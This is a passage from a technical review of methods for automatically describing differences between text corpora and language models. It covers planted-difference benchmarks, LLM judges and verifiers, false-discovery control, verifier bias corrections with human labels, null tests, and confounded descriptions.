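| Hypotheses from examples | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Hypotheses revised using errors | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

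A model that had read no data mentioned 71% of the planted features, partly because the judge had to accept a match if two hypotheses shared any input variable, even if their claims about its effect differed, and partly because some of the planted rules were easy to guess. Without data, all four models had an HDR above 50% on the simplest versions of college admission and shoe sales, but below 20% on voting and personality. Recall on planted differences that a language model can guess without data therefore partly measures the model's prior knowledge.

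Liu and colleagues tested this by reversing the admission rules, so that students with an F in maths were admitted. With simple rules, all the models except GPT-4o-mini still found the answer. With more complex rules, the average HDR fell below 15%, and Qwen scored 0% when there were many distractors. If this also holds for real corpora, proposers are most likely to miss differences that contradict common expectations, which are often the ones a user most wants to know about.

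The four models are much weaker than current ones, so these figures probably understate what a system could find today. The comparisons between easy and hard conditions are more likely to hold, but confirming that would require repeating the test with later models.

### Other benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*HypoSpace* (2025) can measure recall exactly because it lists every hypothesis that fits the observations. A program checks whether each hypothesis from a model is valid and distinct from the others, then calculates what fraction of the full list the model found. This requires a closed set of possible hypotheses, and there is no such set for the differences between two collections of reviews.

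*Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) plants one to three rules, such as "a red object on the left", in descriptions of coloured objects based on the game Zendo. An example counts as positive if any of the rules holds. The paper varies the number of examples from 50 to 200, as well as the wording and the share of positive examples. Its scores measure how well the hypotheses classify examples, not recall, the share of planted rules found. If half the examples are positive and two rules each account for half of those, a system that finds only one rule would have 75% accuracy but 50% recall.

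The same paper shows that results from one kind of planted rule may not carry over to another. With GPT-4o, a method that repeatedly refines its hypotheses was 96.7% accurate on a dataset about shoes and 50.0% on Zendo. HypoGeniC scored 51.7% on the shoe dataset and 73.3% on Zendo.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) also measures accuracy. Its system, ExperiGen, was the most accurate in nine of ten comparisons that included HypoGeniC and HypotheSAEs. ExperiGen can write and run code, which let it test a hypothesis about how comments rank within their threads. A verifier that reads one comment at a time couldn't test that hypothesis, and a benchmark made only of single-text predicates would not reveal that the verifier misses such differences.

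Work on data tables has gone further than work on text in testing whether systems can recover several hypotheses at once. *Searching for What Matters* compares its system with eight others, including statistical methods and coding agents. Every system that needs a language model uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the comparison separates the quality of the method from that of the model. The best *DiscoveryBench* score cited in *Agentics 2.0* (2026) is 33.7 out of 100.

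Tables are probably an easier test than text in one respect, because their columns already name the variables. In HypoBench, the average HDR of all four models fell when the planted features appeared in natural sentences instead of plain lists.

### Deciding whether a description matches

All these scores depend on what counts as finding a planted difference. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery, reports that some benchmarks use BLEU and ROUGE to compare a hypothesis with the correct one by the words they share. This fails when a hypothesis states the correct difference in other words.

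Most text benchmarks therefore ask a language model whether the two descriptions mean the same thing. SYND5 used Anthropic's Claude v1.3 as the judge, which could answer "yes", "related" or "no". Its instructions gave "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as an example of related topics. Zhong and colleagues scored the same systems in three ways. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with GPT-4 as the proposer.

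| System | Same meaning, judged by Claude | Same meaning, judged by GPT-3 | Related meaning also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and verifier | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Verifier only | 15 | 9 | 43 |
| Goal only | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Neither | 5 | 2 | 24 |

Changing the judge made little difference to the best system's score, but accepting related answers doubled it. The looser rule also reduced the relative differences between systems. Stating the goal raised the score of the system with a verifier by 80% under Claude's strict judgement, but by only 23% when related answers counted. Even a randomly chosen description from a proposer with no goal was accepted 24% of the time under the looser rule, so part of the best system's 53% may reflect descriptions that are only loosely related to the right subject.

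The alternative is to ignore the wording and compare the texts each predicate is true of, as the 2024 method and HypotheSAEs did with F1. Suppose a tenth of the articles about sport concern a team recruiting new members. If "is about sport" is the planted predicate, the description about recruitment has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. The same description would score 0 with the strict judge and get full credit under the looser rule. F1 can also give the lower score, as it did for the description of Atlantic storms in the Wikipedia test.

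*Searching for What Matters* can apply a more exact rule because its experimenters control how the data are generated. Its evaluator uses 60,000 samples drawn after an intervention and allows a 10% error in effect size. *DiscoveryBench* instead has a language model break each hypothesis into parts and score its context, its variables and the relationship between them. A system that identifies the right variables but reverses their relationship can therefore get credit for the variables but not for the relationship.

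The score also depends on how broad the planted predicates are. Zhong and colleagues built another version of SYND5 from real New York Times articles, using nine topics, such as politics and the arts, and ten locations. GPT-4 with the goal and the verifier solved 55% of these problems, twice its score on the synthetic texts. Broad categories are probably easier to match exactly than narrow ones, so a higher score on one benchmark doesn't mean the system would miss fewer differences in someone's own data.

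## False, vague and trivial descriptions, and the tests used against them in 2026

Experiments with planted differences show what a system misses, but a user also needs to know which of its reported descriptions to believe. The 2023 system tested its findings for significance, and in 2026 Pope and colleagues built a pipeline around such a test. Their results show which kinds of descriptions the test rejects and which it accepts.

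### How the pipeline tests a description

The pipeline looks for side effects of changing a language model, for instance by training it further. It groups prompts by meaning, and both the original and the altered model answer them. For each group, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes one description of how the two sets differ, in at most about 100 words.

The verifier, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, then receives the description and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 has not read, without the name of the model that wrote the answer. Using the description, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the original model rather than the altered one. Unlike validity, this score measures how much the description helps to identify which model wrote an answer.

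A Mann-Whitney test ranks all the scores for a description and checks whether one model's answers tend to rank higher, which amounts to testing whether the AUC is above 0.5. With $N$ scores, half from each model, the lowest AUC that passes is about

$$0.5+\frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where $z$ depends on how strict the test is. It must be strict because there are many descriptions. With 135 worthless descriptions and an ordinary 5% threshold, about seven would pass by chance.

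The pipeline therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5%. The procedure sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with $0.05\,i/M$. It finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts that description and all those before it. With 135 descriptions, the limit is 0.00037 for the smallest p-value and 0.015 for the 41st. To reach the first limit, a description needs a $z$ of 3.37, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72 with 80 scores and 0.60 with 400.

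### Planted personas

To test the pipeline, Pope and colleagues compared a Gemini model with a copy instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist or a supporter of gun rights. They ran the experiment four times for each of 36 personas. The prompts came from the same 36 categories and asked whether the model would make a given statement, so each persona had 35 groups of prompts on other subjects.

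On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed the test, but only 65% of the groups, or about 23 of 35, produced one that named the planted persona. About 12 descriptions per run passed without naming the only thing the experimenters had changed. These had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the descriptions that named the persona. On prompts from other groups, the averages were 0.82 and 0.92. The gap is wider there, but the scores still overlap, so no cutoff would separate the two sets cleanly.

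In one worked example, the experimenters planted the persona of a believer in Hinduism in a copy of a model, and gave both models the statement that attraction to people of the same gender is natural. The original answered as an AI without personal opinions, while the copy wrote about the Vedas and righteous conduct. This suggests that a description mentioning only the copy's willingness to give opinions would separate most answers to most prompts, whichever persona the experimenters had planted.

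A pass therefore shows that a description helps the verifier tell the two models apart on new prompts of the same kind, and that this is unlikely to be due to chance. The description may still not name the cause, and parts of it may be false. Pope and colleagues make the same point and recommend reading such descriptions as indicators of a difference.

The pipeline reportedly recovered the persona in every run, but the measure was lenient because one matching description out of 35 counted as recovery. If the judge that matched the descriptions wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated ones, it would find at least one match in 83% of runs even if the pipeline had recovered nothing. On 60 descriptions, the judge agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with the other 77%, and the two raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

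The 65% is more informative, but the rate varied widely between personas. The pipeline named the Confucian persona in 87% of groups but the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights in only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to play that persona. Yet prompts about LGBTQ rights were among the best at exposing other personas, so the choice of prompts affects the findings in ways that would be hard to predict.

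### Three altered models

Pope and colleagues then examined three real changes, using three sets of prompts. The first set has 135 categories of statements about values and personality. The second, BOLD, has 50 groups of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and the third, TruthfulQA, has 15 groups of questions that tempt people into false answers. The table shows the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs, and their mean AUC in brackets.

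| Change | Personality (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Scores per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) | 120 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) | 200 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 (0.59) | 0.67 (0.58) | 400 |

(The paper's prose swaps the last two prompt sets, but 25 descriptions can't have passed out of TruthfulQA's 15.)

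The edited model is the best example of a side effect that a standard test would miss. The researchers had changed ten facts in the model, including an eighteenth-century theatre director's place of death, which became Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model's answers on a yes-or-no test of the personality statements moved by only 1.5 percentage points on average. But in free text it often drifted into Soviet and Albanian politics, and it turned entertainers into exiles and political prisoners.

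The unlearned model shows what happens when there is little difference to find. GPT-5 still wrote 135 descriptions for the personality prompts in each run, including one in which it called the original model more straightforwardly utilitarian. None passed the test in any of the three runs, which is good evidence that the test removes unsupported descriptions.

Finding no description that passes is weaker evidence that the two models answer these prompts alike. With 400 scores, a description needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass, unless several others also passed. The test would need about 2,400 scores to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.55 at the strictest limit.

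The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the verifier. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite or GPT-5-nano replaced Qwen, the count for the model trained on reasoning changed little. For the edited model, it fell by about half, from an average of 29 per prompt set to 14 and 17. For the unlearned model, Qwen passed about ten descriptions in total, Gemini one and GPT-5-nano two. The evidence for the side effects of unlearning that Pope and colleagues report, such as leaving blanks in place of facts, therefore comes largely from a single verifier. But Qwen may be more sensitive than the other two, since its scores separated the models better in most comparisons.

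### Why long descriptions pass

The descriptions that passed are often long. One for the unlearned model contrasts a focus on the video game Guitar Hero and the biographies of Western musicians with a focus on celebrity court cases and Korean pop, then adds several claims about individual rappers. It had an AUC of 0.57 and mostly lists what happened to be in the answers that GPT-5 read.

Such lists pass the test more easily because the verifier can give a high score for any item on them. Suppose the altered model has a trait in 30% of its answers and the original has it in 10%. A description of this trait alone would have an AUC of 0.60 and would fail, since the strictest limit is 0.68 with 135 descriptions and 120 scores each. Now suppose one description names three independent traits of this kind, and the verifier gives a high score if any of them is present. At least one is present in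 66% of the altered model's answers and 27% of the original's, so the AUC is 0.69 and the description passes.

Adding a false claim to a description that lists three traits barely lowers its score. If the fourth trait is equally common in both models, at 5%, the AUC falls only from 0.693 to 0.683. The description still passes, and a reader could not tell that a quarter of it is wrong.

Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the test encourages this bundling. To address it, they have GPT-5 read all the descriptions that passed and summarise them as separate themes, which are much easier to understand. But the pipeline doesn't test the themes, so the part of the report that people are most likely to read has no statistical support.

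Condensing a description can make it much worse at distinguishing between text distributions. For prompts about narcissism, one description of the model trained on reasoning had an AUC of 0.90, which fell to 0.75 when the researchers condensed it by hand. Condensing another description raised its AUC slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75.

A stricter remedy is to split each description into single claims and test each one. At an AUC of 0.60, each of the three traits above would then need about 380 scores just to reach the limit. 400 scores cost about three cents at the prices in the paper, less than it cost to have GPT-5 write and summarise a description. Splitting would probably reduce the number of passes, but each pass would support a claim that a reader could check.

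### When the verifier makes mistakes

Splitting doesn't help if the verifier misreads the texts. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of texts with a property that it marks as having it, and let $f$ be its false alarm rate, the share of texts without the property that it marks anyway. If the true share is $p$, the verifier reports

$$s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a verifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and a property is true of 30% of the texts in A and 20% of those in B. The verifier will report the property in 34% of A (0.27 + 0.07) and 26% of B (0.18 + 0.08), so the measured validity, the difference between the two rates, falls from 0.10 to 0.08. As long as the error rates are the same for both corpora, a verifier whose sensitivity exceeds its false alarm rate can understate a difference but can't create one.

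Suppose instead that the property is true of 20% of both corpora, and that the verifier's false alarm rate is 10% on A and 5% on B. The verifier then marks 26% of A and 22% of B as having the property. With 500 texts from each corpus, this gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14). With 5,000 from each, the p-value is about three in a million. More data reduce random error but not the verifier's bias, so the false finding looks more certain. The bias can also reverse a real difference. If the property were true of 22% of B, the verifier would mark about 24% of B, still below the 26% for A.

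Testing descriptions on held-out texts doesn't expose the verifier's mistakes, because the verifier makes the same mistakes on those texts. Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't expose them either, because it only limits false findings that arise by chance.

Error rates can easily differ between corpora. One cause is the halo effect, when a text seems to have a property because it has a related one. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues warned their crowd workers that "The airline staff was really nice! Enjoyable flight" does not mention a good breakfast. A verifier that made this mistake would make it more often on the airline with happier passengers. Length could have a similar effect, since one corpus often has longer texts than the other. According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), language models tend to prefer longer and more detailed options.

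Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as marking sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, the same comparison as validity. They ran each test with labels from people and then with labels from 18 language models, using several prompts.

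With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels, and with small models about half did. Most errors were missed differences. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was off by 41–77% on average. The choice of prompt had little effect overall, but for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, a researcher who tried several models and prompts could find a combination that produced a false positive. Choosing the verifier and its prompt before looking at any results prevents this search.

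An error in these rates means that only one of the two tests was significant at the 5% level, even if their p-values were 0.04 and 0.06. The error rate approached 70% for hypotheses near that threshold. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also older than the verifiers of 2026, but even the most accurate ones were often wrong. Accuracy explained less of the variation in risk than the type of task did.

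### Correcting the verifier with a few human labels

A small sample of human labels can remove the verifier's bias. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the verifier labels all $N$ texts in a corpus and people label a random sample of $n$. If $L$ is the verifier's label and $H$ the human one, the corrected share is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-L_j)$$

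The second term is the verifier's average error on the sample. In the example with equal true shares, it would be about −0.06 for A and −0.02 for B, bringing both estimates back to 20%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) points out that the uncertainty from the human sample then depends on how much the two labels differ rather than how much the texts vary. An accurate verifier therefore needs fewer human labels.

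With 5,000 texts and 200 human labels on each side, the corrected validity has a standard error of about 0.029. Using only the human labels gives 0.040, and it would take about 375 labels per side to match the corrected figure. The uncorrected validity has a standard error of 0.009 but is centered on the wrong value. With the correction, a real difference of 0.05 would reach significance only about 40% of the time.

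Design-based supervised learning uses the same idea when some texts are more likely than others to get a human label. It replaces each text's label with

$$L+\frac{R}{\pi}(H-L)$$

where $R$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability, fixed in advance, that a person would label it. If people label 200 of 5,000 texts at random, $\pi$ is 0.04, so each disagreement counts 25 times to stand for the texts that nobody checked. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for both methods, the Python package ppi_py and the R package dsl.

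Both methods require the labelled texts to be a random sample with known selection probabilities. An analyst who checks only the texts that look doubtful, without recording how likely each was to be chosen, can't correct the total this way. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) allocates more human labels to the groups where the model is expected to be least reliable, but it sets the selection probabilities and so can correct for them. Keeping the verifier's probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no can also save labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this can materially improve the efficiency of the estimates.

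Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of the hypotheses without a real difference came out as false positives. Combining human and model labels without a correction gave a rate of 30–40%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method brought false positives down to the intended level, but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of conclusions were still wrong. These results favour human labels for reporting a new difference. Someone searching for possible side effects may prefer to accept more false positives and check them afterwards.

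The corrections also assume the human labels are correct. Baumann and colleagues made this assumption reasonable by removing every text on which the annotators disagreed, but a researcher with real data can't always do that. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to human labels that may be wrong.

Human checking is practical for a shortlist of descriptions but costs too much for everything a pipeline produces. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues spent about $1,500 to have crowd workers check 21 descriptions, or about $70 each. They chose the 21 from 3,296 that their model verifier had accepted, partly because those 21 looked likely to pass. Thirteen passed at a false discovery rate of 10%. The other eight may be false, or the samples of fewer than 200 texts may have been too small to confirm them.

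### Comparing a source with itself

A null test checks the whole pipeline instead of a single description. The analyst splits corpus A at random into two halves and runs every step on them as if they were A and B. When comparing models, she instead has the same model answer the same prompts twice. Any description that passes the pipeline's significance test is false. If that test controls the false discovery rate at 5%, at most about one run in twenty should produce any passing descriptions.

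The September 2026 comparison of driving images included such a test, which showed that the model kept reporting a difference between shuffled sets. The closest equivalent in Pope and colleagues' work is the test of the unlearned model on personality prompts, but there the two sets of answers came from different models. A same-source test would have distinguished between the two possible readings of those results, because any description that passed would have been an error.

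Null tests, which compare two random halves of A, can reveal that the proposer has read the test texts or that the significance threshold is too loose. They can't reveal that the verifier has different false alarm rates on A and B, or that a difference between A and B is spurious, because both halves come from A.

A stricter null test would allow for differences that shouldn't matter, such as the shift that can occur in a model's answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. With enough answers, a test would otherwise detect this shift. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes a statistical test whose null hypothesis includes such shifts. The same idea would work for descriptions. An analyst could compare a model's answers to the original and reworded prompts, and treat a difference between two models as interesting only if it is larger than the difference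 that rewording alone produces.

### Vague, trivial and confounded descriptions

None of these tests is designed to remove descriptions that are true but unhelpful. The simplest safeguard against vague descriptions is to let the verifier decline to judge them. Zhong and colleagues gave their crowd workers the option "Confusing/Cannot be decided", with "is better than group B" as an example of a description that calls for it. The answer counts as two neutral ratings of 0.5, so if everyone chooses it for every text, both corpora average 0.5 and the validity is zero. Pope and colleagues' verifier had to return a number for every description, however vague.

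Vague descriptions need narrower predicates. In a rating guide for a retailer who compares negative with positive reviews, Zhong and colleagues gave no points to "accuses the team pushing out a bad product", one to "asks for a more durable product" and two to "says the wrench is missing". Only the last identifies what to fix. But few reviews would mention a wrench, so the most useful description would probably have the lowest validity, and a system that ranks by validity or AUC would place it last. Kempf and colleagues avoid this by scoring frequency and accuracy separately.

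Trivial descriptions can be narrow and still tell the user nothing new, so they need a different remedy. When A contains negative reviews and B positive ones, "contain more negative language" will almost certainly pass. Zhong and colleagues rated a description's novelty by whether someone who knew the user's goal could think of it within five minutes without seeing the texts. Stating the goal in the proposer's prompt raised the share of proposals they rated fully relevant from 52% to 79%, and average novelty from 0.97 to 1.24 out of 2. The gain in novelty is modest, and the raters agreed less about novelty (a kappa of 0.37) than about relevance.

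An analyst could automate part of this check by asking a language model to guess the differences from the goal alone. A description that matches a guess may still be useful. For example, "complain about the crew members" is an obvious guess for an airline, but it could be false, so checking it against the data is still informative. The analyst can safely discard only descriptions that follow from how the corpora were collected.

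Confounded descriptions are harder to recognise, because they can be specific, surprising and true. Zhong and colleagues compared moments that men and women had described as happy, and found that "mentions children or family" was true more often of the women's moments, with a validity of 0.08. They warn that women may mention people of all kinds more often. If so, the validity could disappear when only texts that mention someone are compared, as it did within each group of states in the example about national parks.

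The remedy is to compare matched samples, in this case only texts that mention another person. Matching would suit a study of how much family matters relative to other people, but not one of how often women write about their families. It also doesn't correct for biased raters. Zhong and colleagues note that crowd workers who associate women with family might see family in women's texts where it isn't mentioned.

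Giving two language models the same prompts makes their answers much more comparable, but experimenters may still collect the answers differently. Pope and colleagues let the model trained on reasoning write up to 196 tokens of reasoning before each answer, then deleted that reasoning. Several of the descriptions that passed say that this model shows its reasoning step by step, and some mention leftover reasoning markers. Part of the difference may therefore come from reasoning that ran past the limit and remained in the answer. Raising the limit would show how much of the difference is a habit of the model.
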